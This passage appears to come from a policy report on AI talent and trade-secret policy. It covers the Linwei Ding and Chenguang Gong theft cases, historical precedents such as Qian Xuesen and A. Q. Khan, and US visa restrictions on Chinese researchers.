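Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors can bring a charge of ordinary trade secret theft without proving that a foreign state was involved, and the buyer can be in the United States or abroad. They must show that the defendant knowingly stole the secret, intended someone other than its owner to profit from it, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Each count carries a maximum penalty of 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

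To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organization that such a government controls. The maximum fine rises to $5 million for each count.

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts in 2025. They argued that no government had sponsored the theft and that Ding had never passed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused, because the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. He also found that the intended benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical, whereas ordinary trade secret theft requires intent to provide an economic benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore overstates what the law required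 when it says that prosecutors failed to prove Ding "was working for China".

Even in 2025 Chhabria doubted part of the government's case. He accepted that the memo about public universities and city governments was enough to bring the espionage charge to trial, since it suggested that Ding meant to serve state bodies directly. But he was much less persuaded by the argument that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding meant to help the state when he could have been "benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing".

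### When Ding formed his intent

The trial lasted 11 days. The jury had more than 100 Google documents to consider and deliberated for three hours before convicting Ding on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. At a hearing in May, Judge Chhabria told prosecutors they faced an "uphill battle" on the espionage counts.

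In an order on June 29, he refused both requests on the theft counts because the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he left the question of the Chinese government for a later ruling.

That question depended on dates. A defendant must have the required intent or knowledge when committing the crime, so intent formed later is not enough. On the government's account at trial, Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023. Its evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies, including his talent plan application, dated from September 2023 onward. Chhabria told the prosecutors that he found it "very hard" to infer from Ding's conduct in September or October that Ding had already meant to benefit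 the Chinese government in April.

The government's first answer, from prosecutor Casey Boome, was that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the whole plan, including partnership with the state, as early as May 2022. Juries can lawfully infer an earlier purpose from later conduct, and often do. But the inference gets weaker as the gap between them grows, and here the later conduct came about 5 months after the last upload and 16 months after the first. The evidence showed that for most of that time, Ding was dealing with private companies and investors.

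Boome's colleague Molly Priedeman made the better argument, that the uploads and the December download were parts of one continuing crime involving the same secrets and the same goal. If that is right, Ding was still committing the theft when he was courting state bodies, and the timing problem largely disappears. Chhabria thought the theft was complete in April. He also told prosecutors that they had never asked the jury to treat the December download as theft, so the jury could not have convicted on that basis. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

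On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence from September to December 2023 showed at most "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

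Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two defense lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), point out in their comment on the ruling, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, that ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A thief who seems to be improvising is less likely to have planned from the start to serve a foreign government.

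The ruling's reasoning about timing seems stronger than its reasoning about Ding's wish to make money. The law covers knowledge as well as intent, and someone who hopes to sell a supercomputer to a state body presumably knows the buyer will benefit. According to the Justice Department, the trial evidence showed that Ding planned to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by assisting with an AI supercomputer and developing custom chips. If he had made those plans before he copied the files, his wish to make money would have been a weak defense.

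### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge also fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years, though American judges rarely impose sentences close to such totals.

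The missing day could matter to a foreign national, because US immigration law can treat a theft conviction as an aggravated felony, which is grounds for deportation, if the sentence is at least a year. Deporting Ding would also make it easier for Chinese employers to hire an engineer who knows how Google builds its AI data centers.

Both sides have appealed. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is challenging the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The government's chances are better than they may look, because an appeals court decides for itself whether any reasonable jury could have convicted and does not have to defer to the trial judge. If it finds that one could,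 it can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese entities connected with its funding. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which authorizes sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies the four entities as the company behind MiraclePlus, two venture funds it manages and a business one of the funds owns. The department accused MiraclePlus of giving financial or other support connected to the theft, and sanctioned the other three because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

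The act applies only to thefts on or after January 5, 2023, which include the last few months of Ding's uploads and his December download. The government could impose sanctions without convincing a jury or proving that anyone meant to help Beijing. Ding was the only defendant at the trial, but the sanctions also penalized the people who financed him.

OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, sets out severe measures in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They block the listed funds' property under American jurisdiction, forbid almost all transactions with them and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The direct effect on the two venture funds may be limited, because they are yuan funds and probably raised most of their money inside China. The larger effect may be on other Chinese investors, who now have a reason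 to question a founder who pitches a copy of a former employer's system.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's achievements in AI came from long investment in basic research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. One engineer's theft cannot settle whether that broad claim is true. The largely homegrown team behind DeepSeek lends it some support, while the leak of Samsung's memory-chip recipe to CXMT is a reason to doubt it for chips.

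### Chenguang Gong

Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, received a much longer sentence for a theft that began the same spring Ding finished copying. A defense research company near Los Angeles hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for infrared sensors that detect missile launches from space and warn military aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. According to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, Gong moved more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices in the four weeks before the company dismissed him.

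Investigators also found that Gong had applied many times to Chinese talent programs between about 2014 and 2022, while he worked for a series of large American technology companies. In 2014 he proposed making high-performance converters like his employer's, which turn radio and other signals into digital data. In 2020 he proposed night vision sensors, and his video presentation included the model number of a sensor from a defense company where he had worked.

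Unlike Ding, Gong stressed the military value of what he offered. He told the programs that his converters determined the accuracy and range of radar and that missile navigation often used similar components. In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by traveling to China for the programs, because he worked for an American military company.

| | Linwei Ding | Chenguang Gong |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Google's AI chips, software and network cards | Infrared sensors for missile warning |
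| Copying | May 2022 to April 2023 | March 30 to April 26, 2023 |
| Talent program applications | Late 2023 | About 2014 to 2022 |
| Conviction | Jury verdict on seven theft counts | Guilty plea to one theft count |
| Prison | One year less a day | 46 months |
| Fine | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| Restitution | Nearly $190,000 | $77,408 |

Gong's sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, although he pleaded guilty and was not convicted of economic espionage. His talent program applications probably contributed to the difference. Prosecutors cited "a long pattern of stealing proprietary technology" for China's military in arguing for a heavy sentence. But his files were also more sensitive, since they covered technology that the American military relies on and some carried export control markings. Two judges can also weigh similar facts differently.

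The talent programs do not fully explain Gong's theft either. He copied more than 1,800 of the files, about half the total, after accepting a job at one of the company's main competitors. His last known application to a talent program was in 2022, before the company hired him. He may have wanted the files for a future proposal to China, as prosecutors believed, or for the new job.

### Talent plans as motive, evidence and route

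Ding began copying files more than a year before he applied to the Shanghai plan and stopped months before applying, so the application itself cannot have prompted the copying. The evidence suggests that he wanted to run a technology company, and private investors were willing to back him. The talent plan was an extra source of money and status for a business that already existed. Knowing that the Chinese state pays generously for imported technology may have made the business more attractive to him from the beginning, but nobody proved that at trial. Gong's eight years of applications are better evidence that state money can tempt an engineer, because he kept proposing products similar to those of his employers.

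An application is still useful to prosecutors because it records, in the applicant's own words, what he proposes to do for a foreign government. But people seeking government money usually say their work serves the national interest, and a founder seeking a grant would write Ding's line about China's computing power whatever his loyalties. An application is also evidence only of what the applicant wanted when he wrote it, which may differ from what he wanted when he took the secrets. By contrast, Xiaorong You, the chemist who stole coating formulas, had included state money in her plan from the start, and an appeals court upheld her economic espionage conviction.

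The evidence the Justice Department described supports the claim that Ding applied to one talent program, and there is no public sign that he won a place or received any money from it. FDD went further after the verdict, writing that he had "worked with Chinese talent acquisition programs" to deliver Google's technology to state-controlled firms. Ding moved the files from a work laptop to a personal cloud account and then to a personal computer, which required no action by officials in Shanghai. A rule against joining talent programs would not have stopped him, but closer monitoring of what employees copy might have.

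No AI capability is known to have reached China through Ding. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes Fondo telling the jury that "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". A defense lawyer would be expected to argue this, but nothing made public contradicts it. The State Department found that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which does not require the company to have built anything with the files. Ding also had little time, since agents arrested him about three months after he downloaded the documents to his own computer. What he passed on in conversation is less certain. He spent nearly five months in China meeting investors while he was still a Google engineer, and he could have explained a good deal about how Google's data centers work without opening any files.

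## Weapons scientists as a precedent: Qian Xuesen, A. Q. Khan and the Soviet laboratories

Governments treated experts as a proliferation risk long before frontier AI models existed. During the Korean War the United States stopped Chinese engineers from going home, but it failed to deny China their expertise. In the 1970s a Dutch company let a Pakistani metallurgist handle secret designs for enriching uranium, with little effort to restrict his access. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western donors instead paid its scientists to keep working, and the US Congress offered some of them visas.

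### Qian Xuesen and the detained engineers

Qian Xuesen, whose name American officials spelled Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States as a student in 1935 and became a leading rocket researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He had a security clearance, advised the American military and, after the Second World War, questioned German rocket scientists on its behalf. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and the Army revoked his clearance. He packed eight crates and set off for Shanghai, saying he wanted to visit his aging parents. Federal agents seized the crates and arrested him, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98*, they found no classified documents.

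Immigration officials then started proceedings to deport Qian, but other officials refused to let him leave because they had decided that he knew too much that could help an enemy. He spent five years under surveillance and partial house arrest, though he continued to do research at Caltech. The contradiction was partly procedural. *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956), by the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, explains that immigration rules often required a technical arrest and a deportation order before anyone could appeal or obtain a stay.

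Qian was not the only person forbidden to leave the United States. In 1950 and 1951 the immigration service issued about 150 such orders to Chinese people, all of whom had skills that might have helped the government in Beijing. While the orders were in force, 314 Chinese without advanced technical skills left freely. Officials were therefore sorting people by field of expertise, as current visa bars on some Chinese researchers do.

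The same government was spending money to help Chinese students stay. The Communist victory had cut them off from their families' money, and the State Department spent about $8 million on more than 3,600 students and scholars, or roughly $2,200 each. Congress also let the students take jobs while they remained in the country. By 1956 more than 600 of them held teaching posts at American universities. But the government also paid some or all of the fare for about 930 of the roughly 1,300 Chinese students who left.

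The detention orders ended in stages. In *Despatch 2 from Geneva* (Johnson, 1955), the American negotiator U. Alexis Johnson reported telling his Chinese counterpart that 76 students had been free to leave since April. Qian's order lasted until August 3, according to *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (Hoover, 1955), a State Department cable. By the end of 1955, only 39 of the roughly 150 detainees had left the United States.

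The Committee thought that some detainees had asked to leave only to protect themselves from Communist pressure, since being refused would satisfy Beijing and let them stay in America. But the Committee was defending the American record, and the count covers only the first months after the last orders ended. Some detainees may also have settled in America during the years when they could not leave. Even so, most of the people the government held back seem to have had no strong wish to go.

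Qian planned to sail from Los Angeles for China on September 17, 1955, on the same ship as two other former detainees, and China apparently released 11 captured American airmen in exchange. He became director of China's rocket research. The Los Angeles Times credits him with leading the country to intercontinental missiles, anti-ship missiles and satellites. That is probably too much credit for one person, since China also had Soviet missiles and advisers to learn from in the late 1950s, and its government later promoted Qian as a national hero. But few people in China could have matched his experience with a large rocket program.

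The accusation of disloyalty probably created much of Qian's wish to leave, and detention then delayed the damage by five years. If Qian had sailed in 1950, China would have gained a rocket expert with fresh knowledge while its army was fighting American troops, so a supporter of denial could say that detention worked while it lasted. But he had been a permanent resident since 1947 and at first fought his deportation, and associates said the attack on his loyalty had insulted him. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Charles Lieber, the convicted Harvard chemist who now runs a laboratory in Shenzhen, also moved after an American case had given him less reason to stay.

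China also used Qian's detention against the United States in diplomatic talks. In August 1955 the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) told its negotiators to cite a letter from Qian as proof that Chinese students still could not return freely, in support of its demand that India represent them. The United States agreed in September that people who felt obstructed could turn to the Indian embassy. The State Department said that by mid-December the embassy had reported no cases of obstruction.

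### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan's case supports denial policy much better. Producing the uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the isotope that a bomb needs. In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. Khan had studied metallurgy at universities well suited to this work, and a Dutch subcontractor hired him in 1972.

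The three governments already required a joint committee's express agreement before citizens of other countries, such as Khan, could see confidential information. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament that nobody had asked the committee to clear Khan or told it when he returned to Pakistan in 1975 (Hansard, 1979).

The Dutch checks were weak too. Khan claimed on a questionnaire that he would soon become a Dutch citizen and listed his South African-born wife as Dutch, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. *Part 1* (2021) of an online history of the affair reports that he received secret Urenco documents through a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for the lower level of "restricted". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo many times without clearance but with his employers'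 consent. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them.

By then Khan had offered his services to Pakistan in a letter to its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, written in September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device. He had been in Europe for more than ten years and at the subcontractor for two. His intention to help Pakistan seems to have formed that year, so no visa officer could have detected it in the 1960s. The joint committee's rule would have kept the designs from him whatever his intentions, because they were sensitive and he was Pakistani. Khan's case is therefore a strong argument for controlling access inside the workplace and a weaker one for refusing student visas.

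Accounts differ on how much warning the Dutch had. The online history finds no reason to believe that Khan collected information for Pakistan before 1975, while Carnegie reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he was hired because he asked about matters outside his own projects. If Carnegie is right, the Dutch lacked the will to act more than they lacked information. *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), by the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, also repeats a New York Times report that the CIA twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, to keep watching Pakistan's program.

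Khan took drawings, and a Dutch official told Time that he had also compiled a complete list of the plant's suppliers and subcontractors. Tam Dalyell, the opposition member who called the British debate, argued that the theory of a nuclear explosion was widely understood, and that Khan was valuable for his practical engineering and for knowing where a country with little industry could buy parts.

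One such part was the inverter, which can supply the high-frequency current a centrifuge motor needs. Dalyell described an alleged front company in Wales that bought inverters from a British manufacturer and shipped them to Pakistan. Inverters also had ordinary industrial uses, so in November 1978, about three years after Khan had left, Britain restricted only those with an output between 600 and 2,000 hertz. Dalyell thought that Britain might have recognized the purpose of the orders sooner if the Dutch had reported the breach, but the full Dutch report did not reach London until October 1979.

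Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the technology also spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, but an appeals court overturned the conviction on a technicality. Khan was already beyond the reach of prosecutors, like the engineer who took Samsung's memory recipe to CXMT.

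A report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, had concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. On that view, Khan mainly saved Pakistan time.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, finds that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-restricted materials. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser on nonproliferation, examined 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he explains that the technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research and development program remains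 hard, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. Khan's theft came while the technical barrier was still falling, so even if Kemp is right about today, better security in 1974 could have delayed proliferation by years.

### Paying and admitting Soviet scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of experts lost most of their funding at once, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states seeking weapons. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in a review of Russian science after 1991, report that many leading scientists took top positions in the United States and Europe, while thousands of others left science altogether.

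One response was to pay the scientists where they were. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992 and based in Moscow, funded civilian research by former weapons scientists. It aimed to prevent proliferation without the usual tools of denial. A physicist with a salary and an interesting project has less reason to work for a foreign weapons program. Russia later withdrew, and the center is now in Astana, Kazakhstan.

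In the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which became law on October 24, 1992, Congress made up to 750 immigrant visas available to scientists from the former Soviet states, including the Baltic countries. The Immigration and Naturalization Service limited the visas to people with expertise in weapons or other high-technology fields (INS, 1995). Spouses and children did not count toward the 750 (USCIS, 2005). The same kind of knowledge that had led officials to hold Qian under watch in 1950 now qualified a Russian scientist for permanent residence. *Soviet scientist visa category to expire this month* (1996) reports that applicants needed an approved petition by October 24, 1996. Congress later revived the program.

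The best evidence on grants comes from a private program in which the financier George Soros funded more than 28,000 Soviet scientists soon after the collapse, about 37 times the number of visas Congress had offered. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists just above and just below a cutoff in the program's eligibility formula. Economists have proposed a similar comparison using the age limit of China's Young Thousand Talents program.

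For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications. They also made recipients significantly more likely to remain in science, and the effects lasted. Earlier research had found that grants made little difference. Ganguli attributes the larger effect to the high returns on money where funding is very low, as it was in Russia after 1991.

These results cover only part of the proliferation problem, because scientists can stay in science and still leave Russia. A grant could keep a chemist in a Moscow laboratory or help the same chemist publish enough to win a job in Boston, so it could reduce or increase emigration. An earlier version of the study (Ganguli, 2011) followed scientists through their journal publications, and people who designed warheads in closed cities published much less than university physicists. The study shows that modest support can hold a scientific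 workforce together in a crisis, but it does not measure how many weapons experts would otherwise have worked for Iran or North Korea.

Soviet scientists had also lost their employer, which made them far cheaper to support than an AI engineer whom several companies want to hire.

### How few people hold the knowledge

A denial policy is easier to run when only a few identifiable people have the dangerous knowledge. The United States could issue 150 orders because officials knew who the Chinese rocket and engineering experts were. Urenco's three partners could have reviewed every outsider who needed to see a centrifuge design.

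Frontier AI resembles weapons science in one respect, since the people who have led the training of the best models form a small network. But the wider field is huge, and many of DeepSeek's researchers have worked only in China. A visa officer cannot easily tell which of thousands of students will join that network.

Screening is much harder when threats are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 foreign researchers would pass on secrets, and that a screening test catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everybody else. It would flag nine threats and about 500 harmless people, so about 98 percent of those flagged would be innocent. Applied only to the 50 foreign staff with access to a laboratory's most valuable files, the same test would wrongly flag two or three. That favors screening by access, as at Urenco, over screening at the border.

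### Whether anyone can control a physical material

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make, and every additional bomb needs more. A country with a bomb design but no fissile material cannot build a weapon. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI. The unfinished lithography machine in Shenzhen is an example of how missing equipment limits what recruits can achieve.

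The similarity ends once a model has been trained, because anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them at almost no cost. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than centrifuges. A government has to pick a performance threshold that separates dangerous products from ordinary ones, as Britain did with inverters, and manufacturers can design products just below it.

Controlling equipment may still be a better use of resources than controlling people, because a chip can be in only one data center at a time, while an engineer can teach a hundred colleagues. Khan's supplier list would have been much less useful if Pakistan had been unable to buy the parts.

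### Whether the work is classified

Classification lets a government define which information is secret, decide who may see it and prosecute people who break the rules. Such rules existed in Khan's case, which shows how much they depend on people following them. Most AI research is not covered by equivalent rules, because private companies decide for themselves who may see their unpublished work.

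Supporters of the comparison can reply that a company's unpublished training methods are secret in practice, regardless of their legal status. A company could adopt the Urenco rule and require separate approval for access to its most sensitive work, without any change in visa policy. Linwei Ding's copying at Google suggests that the company's controls could have been stricter.

Qian's crates contained no classified documents, but China gained his judgment. Any classification system has this limit, because it can protect a particular design but cannot remove what an expert understands.

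### How fast the knowledge goes out of date

A single leak of centrifuge designs can do harm for decades because old designs still work. Inspectors found machines based on European designs in Iran and Libya about thirty years after Khan left the Netherlands.

AI methods age much faster, so a government may gain more by delaying an expert. If an expert's knowledge loses half its value every 20 years, it keeps 84 percent after a five-year delay. If it loses half every year, it keeps only about 3 percent. By this arithmetic, five years of detention was of little use against a slowly aging technology, but even one year's delay could matter in AI.

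But an AI engineer's knowledge of last year's training runs soon loses most of its value, which weakens the case for treating each departure as a disaster. A rival gains more from a source who stays inside the foreign laboratory, and a migration ban would not stop that person.

The arithmetic also leaves out ability. During those five years, Qian turned to the theory of automatic control, and in 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, which became a standard text. Particular facts go out of date, but a first-rate researcher keeps learning, and attraction policy is meant to retain that ability.

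### Where the nuclear comparison fits best

The comparison is most useful for countries and groups with little AI expertise of their own. Some capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, may be dangerous whenever someone acquires them. If so, an outdated method for building a model could cause lasting harm, as Khan's old centrifuge designs did when they reached Libya and Iran. Even in these cases, a small state can download an open-weight model instead of recruiting anybody.

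Nuclear policy also had more international backing. By 1979 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 111 parties, and 15 supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had agreed on common export guidelines. AI has no equivalent treaty, so a researcher whom one country refuses can often work on the same problem in another. AI also has far more civilian uses than uranium enrichment, so a country loses more by turning away harmless researchers.

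For China, Kemp's point about organization matters most. Libya obtained centrifuge technology but could not use it well because its institutions were weak. A Chinese AI company already has the engineers, managers and computing experience to run a large research program, so a recruit is worth less to it than Khan was to Pakistan, and keeping the recruit away will slow it less.

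## Visa bars on Chinese researchers and China's limits on travel

In 1950 the United States stopped Chinese engineers, including Qian Xuesen, from leaving because of what they knew. Since 2020 it has refused entry to some Chinese graduate students because of where they studied or worked. China now restricts foreign travel by some of its own AI specialists, a policy closer to the American restrictions of 1950 than to the recent visa refusals.

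### Proclamation 10043

President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* (Federal Register, 2020) on May 29, 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student (F) or exchange visitor (J) visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an entity in China that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy. Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Ties include funding from such an entity, and studying, working or doing research there now or in the past.

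The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, spouses of American citizens and anyone whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion. Officials can also admit a person in the national interest. But the test does not depend on the applicant's own conduct or plans, and an applicant can fail it because of where they studied as an undergraduate.

The bar also applies only to student and exchange visas, so it does not cover a Chinese engineer who joins an American AI company on a work visa, whatever university the engineer attended. Most people who build frontier models work for companies, so the proclamation mainly affects who can train for that work in the United States.

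### How officials apply it

The U.S. government has never published a list of the entities or fields that count under the visa rule. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a study for the Georgetown research center CSET, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) think a list is unlikely because the Chinese government could use it to get around the rule. They consider 11 civilian universities the most likely targets, all of them on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations that face strict export controls. Seven of the 11 are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The same ministry runs the Qiming talent program.

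Tsinghua and Peking University are not among the 11, so on this reading the rule would not have kept out Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, who studied at Tsinghua. A broader reading could include both universities. According to the immigration law firm Chodorow Law Offices, a State Department paper stated that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for classified weapons research. Applying the rule to all of them would bar researchers from most of the universities that train China's leading AI researchers.

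The exemption for harmless fields probably helps few scientists. The State Department has named AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and big data among the covered fields, and Zwetsloot and colleagues found China's own lists of relevant technologies so broad that they could include almost any science or engineering subject.

A consular officer who is unsure about an applicant can put the case into "administrative processing" while other agencies check it. The State Department shares the screening with a targeting center at US Customs and Border Protection. A delay of a few months can make a student lose a place, just as a refusal would. Some science students also go through an older security check called Visas Mantis, and one of Chodorow's clients waited eight years for clearance. Students who already have visas take a risk when they go home, because they may need a new visa to return.

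Applicants have had to infer the criteria from refusals. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* relays students' reports that officers were refusing people because of their undergraduate institutions in China. Some recipients of China Scholarship Council grants, which pay for many Chinese doctoral students and postdocs abroad, also reported refusals. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing, citing reports that officials were applying the proclamation very broadly.

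### How many visas it stopped

Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET estimated, with low confidence, that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. They could check this against employment reports from the 11 universities, which suggested that 2,847 of their 2019 graduates went straight to further study in the United States, not counting those who worked for a year first. They could also check it against a national survey of new American doctorates, in which 546, or 10 percent, of the 5,624 recipients in 2017 with first degrees from China came from those universities.

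The official counts are lower. The U.S. State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* records 107 refusals under the proclamation by the end of September 2020, when the pandemic had closed most visa services. The department had also revoked more than 1,000 existing visas in the proclamation's first four months. In fiscal 2021, which ended in September 2021, it refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation, according to department statistics reported by Chodorow. Later tables give only a combined total for presidential proclamations that suspend the entry of a group of foreigners.

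| Fiscal year | Refused under Proclamation 10043 | Refused under the general line for entry proclamations | Refused for suspected espionage, sabotage or technology transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | 206 | 586 |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Not available | Not available |
| 2022 | Not listed separately | 1,764 | 351 |
| 2023 | Not listed separately | 1,209 | 223 |
| 2024 | Not listed separately | 1,102 | 136 |

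The figures are for temporary visas, and the last two columns include all nationalities. If the department now counts refusals under Proclamation 10043 in the general line, there cannot have been more than 1,764 in 2022, 1,209 in 2023 or 1,102 in 2024. If it counts them somewhere else, the totals don't show a maximum. Refusals could decline because graduates of the 11 universities stopped applying, even if officers did not become more lenient.

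The 2021 count is about two-thirds of the low end of CSET's range. The pandemic probably explains part of the difference, and a case stuck in administrative processing may never be recorded as a refusal under the proclamation. Chinese state media reported only about 500 refusals by mid-2021, according to Caixin Global (2021), but that number was probably based on students who had come forward.

Both sides of the argument can make the order's effect look large or small by choosing the comparison group. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, wrote in 2020 that the order affected 1 percent of Chinese students, or 3,000 of 300,000. But most of the 300,000 were undergraduates, students in other fields or people already in the country. The same 3,000 are 16 percent of new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering, the group the order was meant to screen.

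### The proclamation in 2026

The proclamation has no end date, and only a president can terminate it. President Biden kept it in force. In *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026), Chodorow Law Offices treats it as current law and expects it to affect more of the AI industry. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu, both of which build large AI models. The Pentagon describes both as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with the industry ministry. If consular officers adopt that description, a graduate who once worked at Alibaba could be refused a visa for doctoral study in the United States. This is a lawyer's inference from similar wording in the two policies, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

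The House Select Committee on the CCP argues in *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025) that visa policies still let Chinese defense organizations use American universities. For the report, investigators questioned six universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, about their Chinese students' research.

### The 2025 revocations

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". Proclamation 10043 had already led officials to revoke the visas of some students in the country, but only if they had ties to entities that supported military-civil fusion. Under the new policy, a Party connection or a field of study could be enough to lose a visa, regardless of the student's previous university.

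Rubio did not say which fields count as critical. According to an article from the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank, under a narrow definition the policy would mainly affect graduate students in a few programs with clear defense uses. If officials used all 18 technologies that the government calls critical, it would cover nearly every science and engineering student.

A visa permits travel to the border, so losing one is different from losing the right to stay. Chodorow explains that students may keep their student status after officials revoke their visas, until they leave the country. But the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* notes that a person whose temporary visa is revoked while they are in the country may be deportable. The threat of revocation alone could therefore keep a student from going home for a summer or attending a conference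 abroad.

Within months, Trump offered to welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That is more than the United States has ever had at one time, so the offer seems to be more a signal to Beijing than a target. In July 2026, after Trump accused China of meddling in American elections, a Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), urged him to withdraw the offer because universities present "enormous espionage opportunities".

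Public totals do not show how far officials carried out Rubio's announcement. AAU's *Policy actions against international students* (2026) puts student visa revocations at 8,000 by January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service puts revocations of all visas at more than 100,000. Both totals cover every nationality, and officials revoke visas for many reasons unrelated to China or technology.

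The government has also tried to limit how long students can stay. Students can now generally stay until they finish their studies. The new rule would admit them for a fixed period and require them to apply for an extension if they need more time. This would burden doctoral students, who need five or six years, more than master's students. The first Trump administration proposed the same change in 2020, and Biden withdrew it, according to TIME. Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, reports that the administration presented its July 2026 changes as a way to fight visa fraud and protect national security, while legal experts condemned them. A federal judge paused the new version of the student rule on September 14, 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

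### The fall in Chinese enrollment

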